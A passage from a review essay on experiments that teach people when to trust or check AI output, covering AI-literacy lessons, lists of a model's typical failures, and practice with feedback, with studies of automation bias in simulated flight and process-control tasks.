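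The "machines" video did make people more sensitive to contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 57 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with an average of 62 percent across all groups, and they were no less willing to accept consistent answers. Distrusting self-contradictory answers is sensible, because they must contain at least one false statement. But it could not improve accuracy in this experiment, because Theta's final answer was right just as often when the explanation contradicted it. In ordinary use, contradictions are probably a better sign of error, so the experiment may understate the value of noticing them.

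Fan and colleagues tested whether a lesson protects people from persuasion. They assigned 274 American adults either to watch a video on the history of AI or to play through LLMimic, a tutorial in which players act as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the better of two replies, and they see a score change after each choice. Some examples deal with manipulation and emotional appeals.

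Afterwards, an AI agent asked participants to donate to Save the Children, asked them for money without naming a cause, or recommended hotels. Participants who had used LLMimic had 42 percent lower odds of going along with the agent than the control group (p = .045). The difference in the share of people who went along is smaller than 42 percent. For example, if half of the control group had gone along, about 37 percent of the LLMimic group would have.

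It's also unclear whether refusing was the better decision. The charity was genuine and the hotel recommendations were meant to be harmless, yet compliance fell in all three situations, which looks like general resistance. Fan and colleagues suggest a more selective effect, noting that among people who paid, those who had used LLMimic gave more on average to the charity and less to the agent without a cause. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so the groups being compared may have differed in other ways.

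The clearest selective effect comes from an experiment on health questions, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health* (2025). Ayre, Taba and colleagues recruited Australian adults without a university education and analysed responses from 592 of them. One group watched an animation about the benefits and risks of asking ChatGPT about health, another saw the same material as images, and a control group saw neither. All three groups then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

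For riskier questions, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom or what a blood test result means, the average was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. For safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, the averages were nearly identical, between 3.89 and 3.94. General distrust would have lowered the averages for both kinds of question. People who had seen the lessons reported less trust in ChatGPT but remained willing to use it for questions the researchers considered safe.

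The lesson probably worked selectively because it gave people a way to sort questions. But they only decided what to ask and never saw an answer. Someone who avoids asking ChatGPT to interpret a blood test can still accept a false statement about what the test measures. The ratings also measured intentions right after the lesson, and Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions.

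### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the experiments measured different things. A lesson could make people ask more follow-up questions without making them better at judging a finished solution. If Clerc and colleagues had shown their pupils screenshots and asked only for a yes or no, they might have found as little benefit as Puppart and Aru did.

Lesson length explains little of the remaining differences in results. The text that reportedly worked for Morrill and Noetel took five minutes, and the one that failed in Estonia took about four. Wrong advice from a model still lowered the diagnostic scores of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

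Practice within the lesson is a more promising explanation. The Estonian pupils read advice, while the French pupils carried it out several times and saw the results. The French pupils also practised something close to what the test measured. The workshop used other subjects, and Clerc and colleagues stress that it did not rehearse the science problems. But in both the workshop and the test, pupils received a goal and a ready-made prompt and had to decide whether the prompt was good enough. So the experiment shows that pupils can apply a routine to a new subject two days later, but it is weaker evidence that a general understanding of language models helps. The workshop was also about 30 times as long as the Estonian text, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of time.

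Whether people catch an error also depends on what kind it is. A pupil can find what's missing from an underspecified prompt by comparing it with the problem on the sheet, without knowing the solution. A reader can likewise notice that an answer contradicts itself without knowing which half is true. But a single false fact in a fluent paragraph offers no such clue. This may be why the "machines" video in Chen and colleagues' experiment affected how people responded to contradictions but not how often they relied on Theta overall.

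However, many pupils in the Estonian experiment accepted ChatGPT's solutions even when they contained obvious errors. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer. In another, the four possible ages were 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT gave someone an age of 6, and 21 pupils accepted that answer. Knowing about next-word prediction does not help anyone spot a negative weight. An instruction to check every number in the solution against the puzzle might have helped more. The pupils could not use the tip to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, because they saw only a screenshot.

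Finally, people need some ability to do the task themselves. The Estonian pupils did little better than guessing once they had rejected a wrong solution, and Chen and colleagues deliberately chose questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that among undergraduates who received a chatbot's advice on programming, those who knew more about programming relied on it more appropriately (r = 0.37). The correlation is moderate, and stronger programmers may differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy thinking hard, which had a correlation of the same size. Still, the result suggests that an AI-literacy lesson may most help people who know the subject well enough to check an answer but don't bother to. Pupils who can't solve the puzzle might get better at catching ChatGPT's mistakes by spending an hour on mathematics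 than by spending it on how ChatGPT works.

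## Experiments that teach where a particular model fails

The Estonian pupils read that ChatGPT is weak at mathematics, which gave them no way to tell its four wrong solutions from its four right ones. A more specific lesson might have helped. For example, someone who knows that a model is usually right about percentages but often wrong about fractions can accept its answers about percentages and check those about fractions. In principle, people who learn such patterns can reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

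### How the method works

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, analyse a method for finding and teaching these patterns. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Give the model many questions with known answers, and record which ones it gets wrong.
2. Find groups of similar questions on which it is often wrong.
3. Describe each group in words, such as "linear equations in one variable".
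4. Turn each description into advice, such as not to use the model for these equations, and teach it to users with practice questions.
5. Test whether users make better decisions.

The second and third steps are harder than they sound. Software has to group any questions that don't come with labels, such as a school subject. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) convert each question or image into a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar numbers. They then search for clusters in which people should change how they use the AI. A language model drafts a description of each cluster and revises it after seeing items that don't fit. For a cluster of photographs of empty highways at night, the first draft left out that the roads were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The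 model added the word "uncongested" after two rounds of counterexamples.

Not every group is worth a lesson. Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to choose:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

High coverage means the group accounts for many of the model's errors. A high error ratio means users lose few right answers by avoiding the model there. A good pattern needs both, since "difficult questions" might cover most errors but would also include many right answers.

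Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. One group contains 60 questions, of which the model gets 30 wrong. Its coverage is 30 percent (30 of 100) and its error ratio is 1 (30 to 30). A user who avoids the model on this group escapes 30 errors but gives up 30 right answers. Whether that pays depends on how well the user can answer the 60 questions without the model:

| What the user does with the 60 questions | Right answers in the group | Right answers out of 1,000 |
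|---|---|---|
| Accepts the model's answers | 30 | 900 |
| Answers alone, 40% right | 24 | 894 |
| Answers alone, 80% right | 48 | 918 |
| Looks everything up, 100% right | 60 | 930 |

The user gains only if they are more accurate than the model within the group. The model's accuracy there is 1 ÷ (1 + error ratio), so the user has to beat 50 percent when the error ratio is 1 and 67 percent when it is 0.5.

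Someone who rejects every answer in the group and accepts all others rejects 30 percent of the wrong answers and about 3 percent of the right ones, for a d′ of about 1.3. That is respectable discernment for a single rule that doesn't require looking at the answers. But 70 errors remain among the other 940 questions, and the user may check those less carefully because they aren't on the list.

### Patterns worth teaching

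The method depends on errors clustering in groups that people can recognise. Stringham and colleagues looked for such groups in two sets of questions that were already labelled. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and they mainly analysed mathematics and health. MathCAMPS contains 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with one of 49 skills. They counted a group as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least one time in three.

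| Questions | Model | Teachable groups | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 100% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

So teachable patterns exist, at least for these models. The 100 percent in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because all five mathematics subjects passed the cut-off and the lesson would simply be not to use GPT-3.5 for mathematics. Stringham and colleagues also left out one MathCAMPS skill with 0 percent accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis, although a type of problem that a model always gets wrong should be the easiest to teach.

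Other models' errors follow no obvious pattern. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) tested a model that processes repair claims. Of 1,500 cases, 81 received low scores, and a substantial fraction of these differed from the reference answer only in wording or level of detail. The real errors included omitted repairs, wrong repairs and wrong parts, and no type dominated. A user of that model would have to learn several rules, each preventing only a few errors.

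A model's errors can also depend on a task's complexity rather than its subject. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes the accuracy of language models on a class of simple problems with a formula based on task complexity. A lesson on such errors would have to describe how accuracy gradually declines as tasks get more complex, and users would have to decide for themselves where to start checking.

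People may not need lessons if they can already guess which tasks are hard for a model. The evidence differs by field. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that in mathematics and programming, the difficulty of a task for a model differs systematically from its difficulty as judged by people. But *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments, found that they were more accurate on experiments that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. Experts in the sciences it covered might learn little from a list of weak spots, while someone who assumes that a model good at hard mathematics must be good at easy mathematics might learn a lot.

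Even when a pattern exists, automatic methods often describe it badly. Stringham and colleagues had another language model score, from 1 to 5, how well the descriptions from four methods matched the known groups. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. The clustering method of Mozannar, Lee and colleagues never averaged more than 3.25.

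A description that scores 3 often lacks the detail a user needs. For errors in abstract algebra, the clustering method produced "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could describe almost any hard question. The scores also measure only how well a method recovered the known patterns, so a method could score well and still add several misleading patterns.

### Learning and applying a pattern

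Good descriptions of a model's errors help only if people understand them and can apply them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested whether people could do this under almost ideal conditions. They first examined a real model that answered questions about Wikipedia passages, but found only a few small groups of errors. So they simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

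Fifty people worked through nine examples, each from a different topic. After each one they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two related examples, then wrote a rule for when to trust the AI. Only 25 of the 50 wrote the right rules. Some wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at people, when the topic was musicians. Others wrote answers unrelated to the pattern.

The participants then took a 15-question test with their own rules on the screen. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI, without seeing its answer first. They scored 58.2 out of 100, compared with 57.6 for people who had received no teaching. The comparison is imperfect because the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

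People who had written the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other taught participants. This difference doesn't show that the rules helped, since careful people may both write better rules and answer better.

Even people who had written the right rules often didn't follow them. The AI alone answered 7 of the 15 test questions correctly, for a score of 46.7. On the questions these people handed to the AI, the average score was 53.4, only slightly better than if they had chosen questions at random. Following their own rules would have brought that score close to 100.

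### Effects on accuracy

Teaching people about a real AI has improved their accuracy on one task and made no difference on another. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had people judge whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. People working alone were right 78.5 percent of the time, and an image-recognition model was right 79 percent of the time. Consulting the model didn't help people who had taken no lessons; they were right 77.2 percent of the time. People who consulted the model after lessons on ten groups of images were right 82.6 percent of the time, a significant improvement (p = .042).

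The taught group also chose the AI's answer more often, 25.5 percent of the time compared with 16.5 percent. At least some of the improvement may therefore have come from accepting more right answers rather than catching more wrong ones. The published results don't separate the two, so d′ can't be calculated from them.

A third group practised on examples with feedback but never saw descriptions of the groups. They were right 80.4 percent of the time, not significantly more often than the untaught group. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues think this suggests the descriptions may matter. But the gap between 82.6 and 80.4 percent is small given the standard errors (1.3 and 1.4 points), and different algorithms selected the two groups' practice examples.

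All participants, including those who got no lessons, read a card giving the model's accuracy overall and on certain kinds of image, so the experiment measured what lessons add to that information. Part of the card was no use, because it gave accuracy by the number of traffic lights in the image, and anyone who could count those didn't need the model. The card listed 62 percent accuracy for images with one to four traffic lights and 86 percent for images with none.

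On MMLU questions, with GPT-3.5 as the AI, the lessons had no effect. People who took them were right 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 75.0 percent for people who did not. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than people working alone (73 percent compared with 53 percent), and its explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people without the lessons already had a clue that something was wrong.

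The first reason fits the arithmetic above. Someone who answers 53 percent of questions correctly gains by avoiding the model only on groups with an error ratio above about 0.9. Many weak spots that look worth teaching would fall below that ratio, so avoiding the model there wouldn't help unless the user could ask a colleague or look up the answer.

Software that recognises a weak spot could also tell the user at that moment, so that people don't have to remember anything. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tested this by showing people the questions together with advice on whether to use the AI, without any lessons. Accuracy on the photographs was 81.4 percent, not significantly higher than without the advice. On MMLU it was 69.8 percent, about 5 points lower than without the advice, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .10).

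Cabrera, Perer and Hong took a similar approach with 225 people in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Participants spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. In each task, about 25 people worked alone, about 25 had help from a simulated AI, and about 25 had the AI plus a note on its accuracy whenever an item was of a type the AI often got wrong. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only 3 of 10 items of those types.

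On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the notes were significantly more accurate than people without AI. But they were not significantly more accurate overall in any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without the notes. This second comparison tests the teaching, because the two groups differed only in whether they saw the notes. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

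The notes clearly helped people correct errors in only one of the six weak groups, made up of two kinds of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People could tell the birds apart if they looked, but those who had the AI without the note tended to accept its label. As in the experiments where a simple warning worked, the evidence was visible in the picture.

For fake reviews, the notes made no significant difference in either weak group, even though people had the means to correct the AI. One weak group was reviews with more than three exclamation marks, which the AI judged correctly only 20 percent of the time. Since a review is either genuine or fake, reversing the AI's verdict on these reviews would have been right 80 percent of the time. Participants apparently didn't infer this, so a note telling them to choose the opposite might have worked better than an accuracy figure.

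Cabrera and colleagues unexpectedly found signs that people with notes also relied on the AI more for the ordinary items, where it was nearly always right, perhaps because a list of weak spots makes the rest look safer. They report no significant difference between the two AI groups on those items, so the effect is unconfirmed. If it is real, a failure list can reduce under-reliance as well as over-reliance, but an incomplete list would encourage people to accept the errors it leaves out.

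An alternative is to teach people to do the task better, so that they can check the AI against their own judgment. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) taught people the cues that a model used to identify fake hotel reviews. For example, people inventing a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific details such as a small bathroom. In the first of three experiments with 480 people each, those who had taken a tutorial reached about 60 percent accuracy without further help, slightly more than people without one but well below the model's 86 percent.

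In interviews, people said there were too many rules to remember. When the researchers highlighted the relevant words during the test, accuracy rose to about 70 percent. The tutorials could not have taught anyone when to distrust the model, because the model got all the selected examples right. In the first experiment, 90 percent of those who received the fullest tutorial called it useful, although it worked no better than the others.

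### Predicting failures

Stringham and colleagues argue that team accuracy is the wrong measure of these lessons. A person may correctly decide not to use a model and still get the question wrong, so team accuracy may not improve even when the lesson works. They propose measuring whether people can predict when the model will fail.

They tested this with 20 people, using MMLU questions and the descriptions that Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had generated for GPT-3.5. For each of 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then studied the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants did better the second time (p = .0009).

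The improvement was large by the usual standard, with a Cohen's d of 0.88. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. It is unrelated to d′ and does not measure discernment.

The results varied a great deal by subject:

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
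| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named nearly all the subjects where scores improved. The worst declines came where people seem to have applied a description to a subject it didn't mention. One description listed sociology among the model's strengths, and people probably assumed that this included moral scenarios. Before the lesson they predicted failure on 16 of these questions, and afterwards on only 3. The lesson left them more willing to trust the model on a subject where it was weak.

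There are several reasons to doubt the overall improvement. The study had no untrained comparison group. Participants judged the same questions twice, so the test didn't measure whether they would recognise a pattern in new ones. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who may have tried harder than most people or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Stringham and colleagues recruited them because a pilot with six online workers had produced only two sets of answers the researchers trusted.

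The scoring is a bigger problem because, according to a caption in the paper, the right option in the test was the one that followed from the lesson. Some questions matched none of the taught patterns, and for those, people had to recognise that no description applied. Their score rose from 0 to 63 percent, but before reading the descriptions, nobody could have known what they left out.

Five of the 20 questions appear to have been of this kind. If so, they alone added about 16 points to the average score. The reported gain was 11 points for participants with graduate-level training in computer science and 20 points for the rest, so most of the improvement may have come from questions that people could not have answered correctly beforehand. The experiment shows that people can learn a list of patterns in an hour, but it is much weaker evidence that they became better at predicting the model's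 actual errors.

Measuring how well people predict a model's failures is still worthwhile, because it isolates the first step in catching an error, which is to doubt the answers that are wrong. If a lesson improves predictions but not accuracy, the problem lies in a later step, for instance in people's ability to answer the question themselves.

But correctly predicting that a model will fail is easier than acting on the prediction, which at work means doing the task by hand. In the Wikipedia experiment, even people who had written down the right rules kept giving the AI questions it would get wrong. As with other measures, researchers should report predictions separately for the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Ideally, an experiment would record what people predicted, whether they then used the AI, and whether the final answer was right.

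### How failure lists age

A failure list describes one model at one time. On the MathCAMPS problems, GPT-3.5 had five teachable groups of failures, while the later GPT-4o had only one. Users of GPT-4o would have less to memorise, but nearly nine tenths of its errors would fall outside the lesson. Anyone who kept applying the five old rules to GPT-4o would mostly be avoiding it on problems it could now solve.

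In the earlier example, a user who answers 80 percent of the group of 60 questions correctly gained 18 right answers by avoiding the model on them. If an update allows the model to get 55 of the 60 right, the same user, following the same rule, will get 7 fewer right answers than someone who never took the lesson.

Better models also make it harder to benefit from even an up-to-date lesson. Stringham and colleagues note that for very accurate models, researchers may have to accept groups with lower error ratios because no others are left. At an error ratio of 0.33, the model is right about 75 percent of the time, and at 0.1 it is right 91 percent of the time. Few people can do better than that from memory, so the lesson would have to advise them to check these answers against another source rather than work them out alone.

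As a remedy, Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers rerun their tests after each update and send users new descriptions of where the model fails. Automation would reduce the work, but someone would still need to supply questions with known answers. Those questions should resemble what users ask, because a pattern that accounts for 30 percent of a model's errors on a school mathematics test may account for none of the errors an accountant meets. Users would also have to unlearn the old rules, and none of these experiments tested whether they can.

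Cabrera and colleagues argue that describing a failure to users can help until developers fix it, since fixing one failure can cause others and often requires data that are expensive to collect. This is reasonable for a specialised image classifier that changes once a year. It's less convincing for a general chatbot, whose developer may release a new version before most users have finished learning how the old one fails. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that even when the model stays the same, what is difficult for it varies with the settings used to generate its answers.

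AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that software for predicting agents' failures can look accurate just by recognising which tasks are hard, even if it can't tell a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task. A failure list has the same limitation. Knowing that an agent often fails when it moves data between databases can help an engineer decide whether to give it that job, but the engineer still has to check the data once the agent reports that it has finished.

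## Experiments on practice with feedback

Failure lists depend on someone finding a model's weak spots and describing them. In practice with feedback, trainees see after each case whether the AI was right, and they might notice a pattern that nobody has written down. Even if they don't, seeing the AI make a few unexpected errors might get them into the habit of checking its answers.

Psychologists began testing this idea long before chatbots, on the automated aids that help pilots fly and engineers run industrial plants. They distinguish two kinds of error people make with these aids. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid, which is a form of over-reliance. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid didn't point it out. For example, if a chatbot lists the risks in a contract but leaves out a penalty clause, a reader who never looks for one makes an omission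 error.

### Lessons for simulated pilots

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. For half of them, an automated aid announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

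The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, the students still followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. They also missed 2.4 of the six events that the aid overlooked, while students without an aid missed 0.2 of the same events. Yet the students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent.

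In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) taught people about automation bias and the errors it leads to. The teaching reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Working in a crew of two instead of alone did not reduce either type of error.

This difference makes sense because a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where a wary person can compare it with the gauges. When the aid misses something, nothing appears, so a person can catch the error only by continuing to watch the gauges, and a lesson doesn't free up attention for that.

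### Meeting failures instead of hearing about them

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether people learn more from failures they experience themselves. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some saw the aid fail during training, and others heard only that it might fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked significantly more of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, though still not all of it.

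The effect on following wrong advice is less certain. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that five participants (21 percent) followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. They tended to check little, which suggests that more checking would have helped, but five errors are too few to show that the training prevented any.

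Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey therefore ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students, reported in *Misuse of automation*. The students first spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and had to pass a test before they could continue. The experimenters then introduced the aid, said that it was not perfectly reliable, and warned everyone always to check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid got the first fault wrong. It then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before making a final mistake.

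Of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had only heard the warning. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as significant (p < .03). An exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a p just under .05.

The table shows these results alongside those of another experiment from the same laboratory, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey). In that experiment, the aid failed during training by missing faults.

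| Failure met in training | Error measured later | Only warned | Warned and met failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| One wrong diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Two overlooked faults | Missed the first fault the aid overlooked | 80% | 18% |
| Two overlooked faults | Missed the second fault the aid overlooked | 22% | 18% |
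| Two overlooked faults | Followed a wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Manzey and colleagues conclude that whether 5 or 20 correct diagnoses came before the final mistake made no significant difference. But nearly all of the benefit in their experiment comes from the students who saw only 5. Among those who saw 20, the two groups differed by one person. The experiment is too small to show whether the benefit faded or lasted.

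The evidence on checking is better. Over the two hours in which the aid made 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced the early failure looked at 97 percent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 percent for the others, and the gap did not shrink. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking as before. Judging by a trust questionnaire alone, a researcher would have thought the lesson was wearing off.

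The extra checking also didn't take the students significantly longer. Manzey and colleagues don't report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so d′ can't be calculated. But under-reliance was probably rare, because the readings were enough to determine whether a diagnosis was right, and the students knew how to interpret them.

### Looking without noticing

Checking more information doesn't always help people catch more errors. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of these five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the display had shown a much lower figure.

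An earlier experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at all the necessary readings. People who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through them at their normal pace. They still followed the routine from their training but no longer paid attention to it.

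A reader could fail in the same way by clicking on every link in a chatbot's answer without reading the pages closely enough to see that one contradicts the answer. Employers who count clicks or ticked boxes would record that person as careful. Practice should therefore test whether trainees reach the right verdict, as well as whether they open the source.

### Learning about one kind of failure

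The experiment with overlooked faults also shows that the learning can be narrow. For some participants, the aid missed two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected faults. In the later test, these participants looked at the system's readings about 19 times a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 for those who had only heard a warning. This probably explains why so few of them missed the first fault that the aid overlooked.

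Their experience made no difference to how they treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60 percent of the relevant readings before accepting one, and most people in both groups followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end. The reverse also seems to hold, because in an earlier experiment that Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey describe, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

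This is partly good news, because people learned which function had failed and kept relying on the other, rather than distrusting everything the aid did. But it also means that training has to include every kind of failure that matters. By analogy, someone who practises spotting invented citations may get no better at noticing what a summary leaves out.

A delayed test gave a similar result. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system and returned a week later for a three-hour test. Those whose aid had overlooked faults during training showed very strong automation bias when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis. The training had created differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test.

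People who had only heard a warning also learned quickly from the aid's first failure. Their miss rate fell from 80 percent the first time the aid overlooked a fault to 22 percent the second time, about the same as the trained group's. So the main benefit of the training was that people did not have to learn from a real failure. This matters much more when the first failure could injure someone than when it only means correcting a typo.

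These results seem to conflict with the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. It also concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system. But the experiments above show at most a reduction, which is compatible with training being unable to prevent the bias entirely. Simple practice may also differ from practice with failures. People who spend many hours with an aid that almost never errs mainly learn that checking is a waste of time.

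### Practice with generative AI

The life-support simulation is well suited to training because every fault has a definite cause that a trained person can find. Generative AI is harder to check and fails in stranger ways. It may fail at a task that people find easy even though it succeeds at one they find hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how 577 American adults responded to such failures in an AI tool for drawing diagrams.

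In the first phase, participants saw ten sketches, each with a written request to the tool. They predicted whether the tool would draw the diagram correctly, earning 10 cents for each correct prediction, and then saw the result. The researchers had arranged for one, three or five of the ten diagrams to be wrong. The errors fell on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

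In the second phase, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This rule encourages participants to bid what the chance is worth to them, because a lower bid would not reduce the price and could lose them a good deal. Participants did not see the results of their own requests until the end, so the only feedback they had while bidding came from the first phase.

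People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three errors and 21 cents after five. Both drops were significant. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids slightly more than errors on complex ones (23 cents compared with 25), but this difference was not significant (p = .16). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more.

The bids varied much less than the success rates. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as in the first phase and cared only about the average payoff would have bid up to 45, 35 or 25 cents. Part of the shortfall may be reasonable, because participants now had to write their own requests and might not enjoy gambling. But bids fell by only 6 cents when the success rates would justify a fall of 20, which suggests that ten cases with feedback only partly changed what people expected.

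So feedback affected general trust, but the average bids are weak evidence of whether people learned when to trust the tool. After three errors on simple diagrams, someone who merely counts errors would bid a little less on everything. Someone who learns exactly which diagrams the tool gets wrong would bid very little on simple diagrams and a lot on complex ones, or the opposite if the errors had been on complex diagrams. The eight new tasks included two easier diagrams, two harder ones and four in between, so each person's average bid would be about the same whether the errors had been on simple or complex diagrams.

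The lack of a difference between easy and hard errors is therefore consistent both with people learning the pattern perfectly and with people never noticing it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare each person's bids on simple and complex diagrams. Even that would measure only whether people know when to use the tool, because nobody in the experiment had to look at a finished diagram and decide whether to accept it.

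The traffic-light experiment described earlier came closer to that, but practice with feedback alone did not significantly improve people's accuracy there.

### What makes feedback useful

Feedback has to be prompt and accurate. In the life-support simulation, repairs took only a minute, and a warning light then turned green if the operator had ordered the right one and stayed red if not. Few jobs provide such feedback. A lawyer may discover an invented citation only when the other side objects, and an analyst who pastes a wrong growth rate into a report may never discover the error.

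People also draw conclusions from a lack of feedback. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which good advice raises trust, trust reduces checking, and the lack of bad consequences makes reduced checking seem sensible. An unnoticed error reinforces this loop as much as a right answer does, because the user experiences both as advice that worked. Similarly, someone who rejects a right answer and does the task alone may never learn that the AI was right. Everyday use can therefore leave people with a distorted picture of a tool, even after thousands of cases. A training exercise can correct this by showing whether each answer was right, whether or not the trainee accepted it.

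The errors must also follow a pattern that people can see before they know the right answer. For example, a trainee can learn to check long documents if the AI errs mostly on those. If the errors are random, feedback can teach only how often the AI errs, which many people can already guess. Practice may then help only by getting people to check everything, which is worthwhile only if checking takes little effort.

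Checking also takes skill. The engineering students could act on their suspicions because they had learned to diagnose faults by hand. One early failure probably would not have helped people who couldn't interpret a nitrogen reading. The pupils in Estonia were in a similar position with their puzzles.

### How many errors a trainee meets

Trainees also need to see enough errors to learn from, which is harder when better AI makes fewer of them. Suppose a trainee works through 50 cases, and each AI answer has the same independent chance of being wrong. Suppose also that half the errors are of one type, such as misread dates, and that a trainee needs to see at least two of that type to suspect a pattern.

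| | 20% of answers wrong | 2% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors in 50 cases | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of meeting no errors | About 1 in 70,000 | 36% |
| Chance of meeting at least two misread dates | 97% | 9% |
| Cases needed to meet ten errors on average | 50 | 500 |

At an error rate of 2 percent, more than a third of trainees would finish the exercise without seeing the AI make an error, and they might well trust it more than before. At two minutes per case, trainees would need nearly 17 hours to see ten errors, instead of less than two hours.

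Most experimenters select cases so that errors are common in the exercise. This gives trainees plenty of errors to learn from, but it also leads them to think the AI is wrong more often than it is. Telling them the real error rate could correct that impression, although people who know an error rate don't necessarily act on it.

### From frequent errors to rare ones

The worked example near the beginning included users with better discernment, who rejected 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. Suppose they learned this skill in an exercise where 20 percent of the answers were wrong. In 1,000 of those answers, they would reject 120 wrong ones and 80 right ones, so most of their rejections would be correct.

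At work, only 2 percent of the answers are wrong. If the users behave as they did in training, they reject 12 wrong answers and 98 right ones per 1,000, so almost nine out of ten of their doubts are unfounded. If they look up every answer they doubt, they do 110 searches to catch 12 errors. If they replace those answers with their own guesses, they will probably introduce more errors than they remove.

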